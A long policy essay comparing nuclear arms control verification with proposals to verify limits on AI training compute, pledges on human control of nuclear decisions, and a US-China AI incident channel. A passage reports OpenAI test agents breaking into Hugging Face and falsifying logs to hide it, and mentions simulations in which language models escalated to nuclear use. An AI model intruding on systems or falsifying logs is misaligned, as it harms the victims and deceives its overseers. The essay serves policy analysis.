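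This comparison is weaker evidence for the value of information than it seems. Russia's forces were both capped and open to inspection, while China's were neither, so the comparison cannot show whether the cap or the inspections made Russia more predictable. China is also rapidly building up its forces, which would be hard to forecast even with good data on its current arsenal.

Inspecting warhead stores is a more persuasive idea. The Federation estimates that Russia could add up to 700 warheads to its missiles, so an American planner who starts from 1,550 must allow for 2,250. If inspectors confirmed that Russia's stores held only 300 warheads that would fit those missiles, she could plan against 1,850 until Russian factories made more. New START did not limit stored warheads, which a country would need to exceed the cap quickly, so Albertson's inspections would have been useful under that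 treaty too. The case for them supports a better-verified cap as much as it supports having no cap.

Without a cap, inspectors could report that Russia had moved 300 warheads from storage to its missiles, but Washington would have no agreed grounds for complaint. Vaynman, who has worked on arms control at the State Department, told the Council on Foreign Relations that formal agreements go beyond informal understandings because, when a party deviates or cheats, "there's an understanding that that matters".

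Albertson's plan would also require Russia to exchange information, which it has been refusing to do. In 2023 Moscow stopped the exchange but kept to the limits, and in 2025 it offered to keep the limits without resuming the exchange. Albertson says in the podcast that Russian and Chinese strategy often depends on being opaque and on making Washington less confident. In the written proposal he says Russia has accepted far deeper inspection in the past, but he admits that it may not accept this treaty soon.

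Albertson's more modest suggestion, made a few days after New START expired, might be easier for Moscow to accept. In *Taking a Deep Breath after the New START Treaty Expires* (2026), he suggests keeping the launch notices, promising again not to interfere with satellites, reviving a shorter list of notifications and exchanging data twice a year. These measures would not send American inspectors to Russian bases, so only satellites could check the data, and they cannot count warheads directly.

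### The case for keeping the numbers

Gottemoeller, who has long argued that limits make a rival more predictable, made a practical case for keeping them when New START was about to expire. According to Arms Control Today, she warned the Senate that if Washington ignored Putin's offer and began adding warheads, Russia could add them faster and pull ahead. The Federation estimates that the United States could eventually add about 800 to 900 warheads to its missiles, compared with 600 to 700 for Russia. But her warning was about which country could add them faster in the first years, and those totals don't show that.

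Austin Long, a former Pentagon official, favours a modest upload anyway. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that China's growing forces give the United States more targets to cover. Vaynman doubts that an upload would help, because she sees no reason why Russia and China would not increase their own numbers in response. China was building up its forces while the United States was still observing New START's limits, so American restraint evidently did not stop it. But an American build-up could still lead Russia to end its moratorium and make it harder to persuade China to accept limits later.

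This disagreement reflects a difference of purpose that the debate about verification can obscure. Albertson wants to make American and Russian forces predictable while leaving Washington free to expand its own. Someone who agrees with Long would see that freedom as an advantage of Albertson's treaty. Gottemoeller also wants predictability, but she wants to prevent an upload race too, and an accurate count of Russian warheads would not prevent one if both governments had decided to add more.

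Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association wants to extend the restraint to other countries. In the association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), he calls on the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France to freeze the size of their nuclear forces and promise not to add warheads to existing missiles and bombers. He presents these steps as preparation for verified cuts, not a replacement for them.

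A looser limit might be easier for China to accept. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* cites the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, who thinks China probably wouldn't exceed New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers even if it loaded every launcher it has. A promise by all three powers to stay below 700 would therefore do little to restrain China now, but it would give the United States and Russia a maximum to plan for. The article warns that such a promise could become unstable without formal verification.

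Satellites could replace some inspections. The Federation of American Scientists describes a proposal for "Cooperative Technical Means", in which governments would agree to verify limits by remote sensing instead of visits. Satellites could count missile silos, mobile launchers, submarine tubes and bombers. But this would bring back the difficulty of SALT I, because the easiest way to expand either arsenal now is to put more warheads on each missile, and satellites can't count those.

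### Whether unverified numbers are worthless

Opponents of Putin's offer argued that exchanging promises nobody could check was pointless. Schneider (2026), a former Pentagon official who worked on verification policy, objects in *No Extension of the New START Treaty?* that the offer contained no verification and came from a government that had been violating the treaty for years. Some members of the House Armed Services Committee had gone further in 2023, saying that unenforceable agreements "do nothing to enhance U.S. security".

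The three years after the suspension are a direct test of this claim, and they mostly count against it. Russia had refused inspections and stopped sending data, and it had enough warheads and missiles to exceed the warhead limit by hundreds. American intelligence concluded with high confidence that it did not do so on a large scale. Washington could therefore still rule out the worst case, which is much of what a planner wants from a limit. Schneider is right that Russia violated the treaty, but the clearest violations concerned inspections and data. The evidence that Russia broke the warhead limit is a finding that it "may have" exceeded it by a small number.

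It is harder to say how much the promise restrained Russia. Moscow might have stayed near 1,550 deployed warheads without it, because it had built its modernization programme around the limits, was fighting an expensive war, and could expect the United States to match any increase. Its conduct after the treaty expired may reveal more. Lavrov explicitly tied Russian restraint to American restraint, but he also said that Moscow was in no hurry to deploy more weapons.

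The success of American intelligence may not last either. When inspections stopped in 2020, Americans had been visiting Russian missile bases under START I and New START for most of the previous 25 years. Long says New START's inspections helped intelligence agencies understand how Russia's forces were organized, and analysts could still use that knowledge to interpret satellite pictures in 2024. That knowledge becomes less useful as Russia replaces its missiles and changes what they carry. Michael Elliott, who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the New START talks, expects intelligence estimates to widen from a narrow figure to a range, and military commanders to "probably ask for more stuff". He also worries that experienced inspectors are no longer training new ones.

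Some objections to Putin's offer do not depend on verification. DiNanno, quoted by the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), said that extending New START would not have been good for the United States even if it had been legally possible. He wants a treaty that covers all Russian nuclear weapons and deals with China's build-up. Proof that Russia had 1,550 deployed warheads would not change his view, because he thinks the treaty limited too few weapons in too few countries.

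Nobody has been able to test Albertson's proposal in the same way, because Washington and Moscow have never had inspections and full data without limits. Since 2020 they have had limits without inspections, then limits without inspections or data, and now neither limits nor the treaty's information. The closest precedent, the satellite monitoring of the 1960s, gave Washington much less information than inspectors and a full exchange of data would have.

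## A verified limit on AI training

New START capped warheads that satellites could not count, and a limit on AI training would be even harder to verify. An outsider can see how big a data centre is but not what its computers are doing. No treaty yet limits how developers train AI models, so there is no record of compliance to study, but several research groups have worked out how such a treaty might operate. Most of their proposals would cap training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train a model. Developers measure this in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and a large training run takes more than 10²⁴ (a trillion trillion) of them.

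People who want limits mainly worry about what a model can do, and training compute is only a rough guide to that. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) say a better rule might require developers to show that each system is safe. They settle for a limit on compute because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to write such a rule.

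Computation also leaves physical traces. The large projects these proposals cover use thousands of specialised chips for months, and few companies can make the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that one Dutch firm, ASML, makes all the most advanced machines for printing chips, that three firms make the necessary memory, and that TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors. Thousands of chips in one place also need a lot of electricity and cooling equipment, which shows up in satellite photographs. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect sites that use about 10 megawatts or more, enough to run some 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

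### From chip inventory to response

A verified cap would start with an inventory of chips. Inspectors could follow new chips from a handful of factories to the data centres that install them, but chips already in use are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI estimated that there were 20.2 million advanced AI chips in the world and traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. It placed only 15 percent of them in specific buildings, but it used public sources and looked only for large sites, so intelligence agencies could presumably do better.

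Chips might eventually report their own location. A chip would answer messages from servers in known places, and because no signal travels faster than light, a quick enough reply would prove that the chip was near the server. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the reply, so existing chips are probably not secure enough.

Next, governments would declare their data centres. Inspectors would count the chips at each one and install cameras to make sure nobody removed any. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin immediately if governments let the inspectors in.

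The inspectors would then have to find out what the chips were doing. In a method called compute accounting, a data centre records every job its chips perform, and inspectors repeat a sample of the jobs on computers that both sides trust. If the records are accurate and cover nearly all the chips' working hours, too few hours remain for a forbidden run. The unrecorded share has to be very small. If a site has 10,000 chips, each doing 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and its records account for 95 percent of their time, the remaining 5 percent would add up to 10²⁴ FLOP in less than seven weeks.

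Some methods would not require inspectors to read the records. Scher and Thiergart favour limiting how much data can pass in and out of a group of, say, 128 chips. A model answering questions sends out only text, but chips training a model together must constantly exchange huge updates. A narrow connection would therefore let models answer questions but make training very inefficient, without showing inspectors the details of either.

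Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, organize the possible methods into six layers.

| Layer | What it would do | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Log what each chip runs, for confidential checking | Some features are common, but states could not yet trust them against each other |
| Network taps | Compare data passing between chips with the declared work | Engineers still have to develop the taps and the analysis |
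| Sensors such as power meters | Check that declared work accounts for all the chips' activity | Needs new sensors, sealed enclosures and trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Give staff a safe way to report violations | Nearly ready, but depends on how loyal the staff are |
| Interviews with staff | Look for inconsistent accounts | Nearly ready, but depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | In use, but other countries cannot easily check the findings |

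Baker and colleagues say that each layer, fully developed, could verify compliance on its own, and that several together would cover one another's weaknesses. If three layers each missed 40 percent of violations and their failures were unrelated, about 6 percent of violations would go undetected. But some failures would be related. For example, a government that chose its most loyal engineers for a secret project would weaken both the whistleblower programme and the interviews.

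The technical layers are the least developed, and Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around them until engineers make substantial progress. Their report is a working paper that had not been peer-reviewed. A more recent proposal, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), would put a recording device on the link between a data centre and the outside world. The device is still a schematic design, and it would not help find undeclared data centres.

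Inspection is the most familiar part of such a system. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates visits to data centres and chip factories as "currently deployable" but says they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous coverage. Koopmanschap and Barten propose that if inspectors cannot tell what a group of chips is doing, they switch the chips off and confirm that they stay off. This would be crude but reliable, and would require little knowledge of the software.

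The last step is responding to a violation. Daley points out that catching a forbidden training run after it finishes may be too late, because the developer can copy the finished model. He wants monitoring during training, a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties that start with extra inspections and rise to the loss of market access. The United States might have only weeks to respond to an AI violation, whereas it had years to respond to Russia's banned cruise missile and still found no effective way to do so.

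### The draft agreement of November 2025

Most of this work describes tools governments could use to enforce various rules, but Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a complete draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and believe that developers are not on course to make superintelligence safe. They use the term for AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. Their treaty would postpone superintelligence, perhaps for decades.

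The United States and China would lead the agreement through an executive council and try to bring in every other country, with sanctions if necessary. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, together outside a monitored site. People could keep using existing models.

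Unlike many of the nuclear ceilings, this limit would require governments to give up something they want. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so the treaty would forbid developers to repeat runs they had completed by 2025. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would also mean forgoing useful technology, losing the American lead and risking leaks of secrets through inspection. They think the plan would work technically if governments adopted it now, but say the political will does not exist.

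Their cap is also low enough that hidden violations would be small. The next table assumes the same chip speed as before and one kilowatt of power per chip, in line with Koopmanschap and Barten's figures.

| Size of training run | Chips needed to finish in 90 days | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 3 | 3 kilowatts |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | About 260 | 0.26 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | About 26,000 | 26 megawatts |

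Only the largest of these runs would need a site above the 10-megawatt limit for reliable satellite detection. Enforcing the draft treaty would therefore depend much more on the inventory, and 260 chips are about one in 78,000 of the world's stock. Using a different approach, Koopmanschap and Barten similarly find that governments could control declared sites and new chips even under a low cap, at greater expense, but that hidden sites become impractical to find as they get smaller. If inspectors tracked all new chips, they would have to search only for chips already missing when the treaty began.

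A violation this small may not matter, in which case the Cambridge scholars' standard of adequate verification would allow inspectors to miss it. But applying that standard requires some idea of which violations are dangerous. In 1958 and 1962, American scientists at least had earlier weapons tests from which to judge what a country could learn from a small explosion. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous abilities, so they set the cap low, which makes the treaty harder to verify.

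### Why a fixed cap weakens

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If the computation needed for a given ability fell by a factor of three each year, then after two years a run at a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model that would take 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train today. That is more than was used to train either DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B. The threefold rate is an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. At a twofold rate, the model would take four times the cap to train today, and at a tenfold rate, a hundred times the cap.

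SALT I's freeze on launchers had a similar weakness, because it didn't limit warheads. But American negotiators knew when they signed that one missile could carry several warheads, whereas a government signing a limit on AI training would have to guess what researchers might discover.

One remedy is to lower the cap regularly. To cancel two years of threefold annual progress, governments would have to cut the cap from 10²⁴ to about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. A violator could then complete a forbidden run in 90 days with about 29 chips instead of 260, so inspectors would have to find much smaller sites.

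The draft treaty would also restrict research that makes training more efficient. This would address the cause, but checking compliance would be more like policing the ban on germ weapons than counting missiles. A few people can develop a better training method without a distinctive building or unusual amounts of electricity, and much of the same knowledge has harmless uses. Scher and colleagues propose relying largely on interviews and whistleblowers, but the defector who exposed the Soviet germ programme came forward some 14 years after the ban took effect.

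Even a complete halt to such research might not stop AI from becoming more capable. Daley notes that some models give better answers when they compute for longer, which requires no new training run. Scher and Thiergart also expect developers to get better at spreading one training run across many smaller sites, so inspectors might have to monitor sites that look too small to matter.

### How a limit would end

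A government asked to stop training larger models will want to know when it can start again. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at how earlier treaties handled this, including START, the ABM Treaty and the Washington Naval Treaty. None of them specified a goal that would end the treaty once it was met. They mainly set rules for members that wanted to leave early.

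Finke judges possible conditions for raising the cap by whether they track the real level of risk, are easy to verify, leave governments enough freedom, and have some precedent. These standards conflict. Everyone can verify that five years have passed, but AI may not have become safer in that time. A council of experts could judge safety more accurately, but governments might disagree with the experts about which dangers count and would resent being bound by their decision.

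As a compromise, he recommends fixing the cap for an agreed period while a new organization works out the conditions for relaxing it. But companies that expected the cap to expire on a fixed date could prepare for a rush of larger training runs.

Members could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke bases this provision on a scenario in which a country outside the treaty acquires enough chips to catch up with the members. The members would have time to respond, because the fastest construction of a very large data centre so far took about four months.

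Four months gives less protection against breakout by a member. A country that already has 10,000 chips in a monitored data centre does not have to build anything. At the speed assumed above, those chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in under two and a half days. The notice period would help only if the chips stayed under inspection until it ended and the country did not expel the inspectors.

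### Two tests for dual-use technology

Vaynman and Volpe propose two tests for whether a technology suits arms control. The first is whether outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. If they cannot, verification requires closer inspection. The second is how deeply the technology is built into the armed forces and the economy. The more deeply it is built in, the more unrelated secrets an inspector might learn, which worsens the trade-off between transparency and security.

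Vaynman and Volpe applied both tests to 24 military technologies. Long-range missiles passed both from about 1970, when missiles in silos began to look quite different from rockets that launched spacecraft. Nuclear technology failed the first test, because the same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material. It passed the second because inspectors at a nuclear plant learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft, so governments could accept frequent visits. Technologies that fail both tests fall into what Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone", which includes drones, cyber weapons and modern biotechnology. The only agreement they found there was the Biological Weapons Convention.

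They expect AI to fail both tests too. An outsider could not tell a military model from a civilian one without examining its inner workings, and AI will soon be part of so many weapons and products that no government will allow such an examination.

Data centres suit arms control somewhat better than AI as a whole. A cap on training compute would apply to military and civilian data centres alike, so inspectors would not need to tell them apart, which would be hard because a data centre working for an army looks much like one working for a bank. Inspectors would need to distinguish large training runs from other work, which is difficult but does not depend on the customer. Because it covers civilian as well as military use, such a cap resembles the idea of banning all mechanized vehicles between the wars. It would cost the economy less than that ban because existing models could stay in use,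 but civilian developers would still bear much of the burden.

The second test is harder for data centres to pass. Daley writes that the same chips may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector who checked only the length of a training run might still learn how quickly the country could gather computing power and which sites did secret work, a problem that has no equivalent at nuclear plants.

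Vaynman and Volpe returned to the question in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). They propose an "AI cartel" and reject the popular idea of an AI inspection agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. In the cartel, leading countries and companies would agree to make military AI recognizable, for instance by giving it special hardware or a hidden digital mark. This might make later limits on particular weapons easier to verify. The agreement would not stop anyone from training a more powerful model, and a government that wanted to cheat could use an unmarked civilian one.

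They also argue that no single country could impose rules on AI because the technology has no choke points. This is hard to reconcile with the supply chain that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, in which some essential machines come from one company. The two pairs of authors differ partly because they want to control different things. A few firms can restrict the supply of chips, but Chinese companies have built competitive models despite American restrictions on chips.

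### The case against counting

A more basic objection is that AI is the wrong kind of thing to count. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, call AI a general-purpose capability that depends on chips, factories, talent and energy. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and help with a fraud at noon, and no inspector would find any change in the stock of weapons. They also expect China to cheat while American law held American companies to the rules. They want the United States to keep its lead and deny China chips. (According to a note at the end, Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, largely wrote the part of the article that makes the argument about counting, based on a conversation with one of the authors. The argument stands or falls on its merits either way.)

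This is a good objection to a treaty on how people use AI, but it applies less well to one on how developers train it. Inspectors would count chips and hours of computation, which exist in definite amounts regardless of what the finished model does. Dodge and Hochberg's policy also requires governments to track chips, including those already sold. They describe how badly current export controls do this tracking, with chips reaching China through false declarations and Chinese customers renting them through cloud services. If such evasion continued, it would defeat an inventory as well as an embargo. But the countries that joined the treaty would, at least officially, cooperate with an inventory.

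Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reads the record more hopefully. He finds that the strongest nuclear verification systems, such as New START's, have had no known major failures, although weaker earlier systems missed serious violations. The difficulties he foresees for AI include secrecy, expense and a lack of legal authority, but he argues that preparation could reduce each to a level that governments accepted in the nuclear case. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their missile bases were, and the location of a data centre is no more sensitive.

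Much depends on whether engineers can produce secure, private and affordable ways to check chips. Baker assumes they will, but two years later he, Kulp and others still listed these among the unsolved problems in a working paper. Baker also sets aside whether governments would want a treaty. Dodge and Hochberg's strongest point is that a country that believes it is winning has little reason to accept a cap, however well inspectors can verify it.

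### Declaring large runs without capping them

Daley considers a less ambitious bargain. In his example, the United States and China agree to announce in advance any training run above a certain size, but do not limit how large a run can be. Companies would keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed. A joint technical body would compare these records with the chip inventory and other evidence, and could ask for access if it found a discrepancy.

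The agreement would give each government warning of the other's training runs, much as launch notices do for missile tests, but it would not stop either from going ahead. An American planner would know about this year's Chinese runs but would still have to guess the size of next year's. Under a cap that she trusted, she would know the maximum size for both years, although she could not be sure how much a run of that size would achieve next year.

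Declarations would need much of the same monitoring as a cap, because inspectors would still have to look for secret runs, but they might not have to catch as large a share of them. If a secret run above a cap is worth 6 in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because it produces a model that the rival has promised not to build, inspectors must catch one attempt in three. Hiding a run that would have been legal if declared might be worth only 1, in which case catching one in eighteen is enough. Governments could also set the threshold for declarations high, at perhaps 10²⁶ FLOP, where runs require sites that satellites can find.

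A country would gain much more from secrecy if a lead in AI could become permanent. Daley accepts that the leading country would then not want to give its rival any warning. His proposal assumes that neither side expects a small lead to last and that both would rather avoid an expensive surprise.

Even then, better monitoring could make agreement harder. One report that a laboratory's chips broke down on certain days looks harmless, but many such reports, combined with satellite pictures, job advertisements and electricity use, might show how reliable a country's computers are and when its next model is due. A rival could also store the reports and analyse them later with better AI. A government that fears this will release less information, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement can then cite this doubt to demand closer inspection, which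 revives the fear of spying.

Daley's argument is plausible, and parts of what he describes happened in the test ban talks. But better technology sometimes broke this pattern. The X-ray scanner at Votkinsk, for example, revealed little beyond whether the inspected country was complying. Daley wants AI monitoring to have the same quality, which he calls filterability. The inspected country should be able to check what a device collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have shown how to measure and reduce leaks of extra information in six narrow tasks, but nobody has shown that their methods would work across a whole treaty against a hostile government.

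He also suggests that American and Chinese scientists test monitoring methods together before their governments harden their positions, as seismologists did for the nuclear test ban, though in much shorter rounds.

### Who would inspect

Some researchers have begun to ask what kind of organization could do this work. In April 2026, the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden ran a two-day event where about 60 people studied its data on past treaties. Their findings are exploratory and based on small samples.

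Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, examined 99 ways of checking compliance in 33 treaties. In treaties between two countries, the countries inspected each other in 95 percent of cases. In treaties with more members, an international body did the inspecting in almost half of cases. Such bodies were also eight or nine times as likely to use remote monitoring. For AI, they propose a new organization that would continuously monitor electricity, chip exports and cloud services. Unusual readings would automatically require it to send inspectors, because governments are often reluctant to accuse a country with powerful friends.

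Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, scored the verification provisions of 31 agreements on a 100-point scale. START I scored highest at 59, New START scored 57, and the Biological Weapons Convention scored only 19. Treaties on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but the team concluded from the exceptions that political conditions often mattered more than danger. For AI, they think reporting rules and inspections triggered by particular events are more feasible than deep access to models and data. Daley's declarations would fit that approach better than the draft treaty would. The scores depend on weights that the team chose, and they measure how much checking a treaty provided for, not whether the checks caught violations.

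Staffing could be a serious problem for any of these plans. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that international nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Inspectors would also have to keep learning. Chemical weapons inspection procedures have changed little since 1997, but the researchers expect AI to change substantially every six to 24 months, so inspection rules might have to be replaced several times during a five-year treaty.

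## AI pledges, warning channels and shared information

No government has accepted a verified limit on AI training, but some have agreed to weaker measures. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, though neither country can check whether the other complies. In 2026 their governments agreed to set up a channel to warn each other about AI accidents, without limiting what either may build.

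### Who decides to use nuclear weapons

When Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary included the same point. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in a briefing archived by the American Presidency Project that the two countries had never made this statement before.

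The pledge covers the decision but not the information behind it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a Pentagon plan to have AI sort and analyse information from all the armed forces for commanders. The plan would also connect nuclear command and control to the same system. A president could therefore keep the decision and still depend on software to determine whether missiles were coming, with little chance to question it in the few minutes available to respond.

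Fujimoto and Benz also summarize experiments in which language models played national leaders in a simulated world. All five models in a 2024 study tended to escalate. They chose peaceful actions more often than violent ones, but most of them occasionally chose extreme violence or nuclear weapons. These games are weak evidence of how an army would use such models, but they help explain why two rivals might both want a human in charge.

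Neither government can inspect the other's nuclear command system to check the pledge, but neither may be very tempted to break it. Leaders have little reason to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons. An automatic retaliation system would deter an attack only if the rival knew about it, so there would be little point in building one secretly unless a government feared that a first strike would kill its leaders. It seems more likely that officers would keep the final decision but gradually get used to accepting the software's recommendations, without anyone thinking they had broken the pledge.

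### Weapons that choose their own targets

Autonomous weapons raise the same issue at a lower level. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) defines them as weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention after a person activates them. The operator may not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when. Many military drones don't qualify because a person still picks each target, and some autonomous weapons use no AI.

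Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. In October 2026, 163 states supported a UN resolution calling for negotiations on an agreement.

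The convention's review conference met in Geneva the following month and ended early on 21 November without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so a single objection could block negotiations. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of government experts now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", but the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity.

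### Inspecting something that can change overnight

Even a binding treaty would be hard to verify. Suppose it required a human to approve every target, and inspectors confirmed that a drone's software asked for approval. The next day, the owner could remove that step from thousands of drones at once with an update, and they would look exactly the same. An inspection of software may therefore be out of date within a day, whereas adding warheads to a submarine's missiles after New START's inspectors had counted them would have taken many months.

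Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the approved software and check later whether it had changed. But armed forces update software constantly for ordinary reasons, especially in wartime, so a changed fingerprint would be weak evidence of a violation. The transparency–security trade-off is severe here because inspectors would have to read the code to find out what had changed, and they might also learn how the weapon recognizes its targets and therefore how to fool it.

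Watching the weapons in use would not show whether a human approved a strike either, because a drone does the same damage in both cases. Anews notes that public information does not always show how far humans were involved in a particular attack. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. Nobody has an equivalent way to detect that an AI system will do harm before it does. Researchers are studying how these systems work internally, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that AI experts would generally accept.

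An unverified pledge can still be useful if a government has little reason to break it. The nuclear pledge may resemble the withdrawals of 1991, in which both countries promised to give up weapons they had little use for. Governments would be much more tempted to break a pledge about drones, because an enemy can jam the radio link through which a person approves each strike, and a drone that can finish the attack alone is then a better weapon. A promise will not reassure a government that suspects the other side has such drones.

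A pledge also gives people inside a government a reason to object. An officer or lawyer who opposes a fully autonomous weapon can cite what the president promised, and a leak about the weapon would also reveal a broken promise. The ban on germ weapons worked partly in this way, although it did not stop the Soviet programme. Even with a pledge, a military planner cannot assume that a rival's weapons will wait for human approval.

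### The channel of September 2026

The American and Chinese governments announced their arrangement for AI accidents on 25 September 2026, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington. The White House's summary, reported by AFP in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), lists a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a separate "US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which would next meet by November. President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and the White House said that Xi had agreed to use the term. But China's own statement used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" for the talks, according to *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (Express Tribune, September 2026).

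The two leaders also stressed different things. Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. Xi said the two countries should make sure AI development was "always under human control". Neither accepted any limit. The Greek site InfoCom noted that the White House had not said when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would tell the other.

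In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue had begun and that he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The channel would let either side promptly warn the other about a serious incident. Two days later, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still described the channel as under development.

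### When an accident looks like an attack

The channel might be used for incidents like one that summer. OpenAI was testing agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, when nearly 700 of them broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, which cites Reuters, the agents falsified logs to try to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

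Suppose the agents had broken into a Chinese hospital network instead. Chinese investigators would have found hundreds of programs working together from American computers and covering their tracks, as they would expect in a state attack. China might have retaliated against the United States for something no American official had ordered. American officials could have promptly explained the intrusion to China, much as a leader can use a hotline to explain an unexpected troop movement.

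But the American government could not have sent an accurate warning in the week after the attack ended. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published in August 2026, dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other.

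An example with invented figures shows how much those domestic rules matter. Suppose China suffers 100 serious intrusions from American computers, of which 20 are deliberate state attacks and 80 are accidents. The United States warns China of 90 percent of the accidents in time, and falsely describes 30 percent of its attacks as accidents. The next table shows the probability that an intrusion is an attack, with and without a warning.

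| Share of accidents reported in time | Chance of an attack if Washington sends a warning | Chance of an attack if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 8 percent | 64 percent |
| 25 percent | 23 percent | 19 percent |

In the first row, the receiving government has reason to be reassured by a warning and alarmed by silence. In the second, American companies are slow to notice their own accidents, and the government has reason to think an attack slightly more likely after a warning than after silence. The channel could then do harm, because the government would have reason to distrust an honest warning.

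Washington could make a warning more believable by stopping the agents and showing Chinese investigators how they got in. This would also reveal something about an American company's systems and how well the company controlled them. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that its durability will depend on how the two governments protect sensitive information.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to deal mainly with accidents that cause serious physical or economic harm. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents from deliberate attacks that use AI. The channel is better suited to accidents, since a government that ordered an attack has no misunderstanding to correct. It might also help with attacks by criminals or other private groups. According to the news site Arab48, Bessent said before the summit that the two countries had discussed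 cyberattacks by such groups as well as uncontrolled agents.

### Racing to the Precipice

The channel would not tell either government how close the other was to building a more powerful model. Governments that overestimate a rival's progress may rush needlessly, and sharing that information could help prevent this. But *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) showed that sharing it can also make a race more dangerous.

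In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's AI works properly with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

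With two teams, µ at 2 and *e* at 1, each team has a 50 percent chance of winning if neither knows even its own capability and both choose full safety. A team that cut its safety level *s* by 0.01 would raise its chance of winning by half a percentage point, but would add a 1 percent risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and loss cancel out, so neither team cuts safety and there is no risk of disaster.

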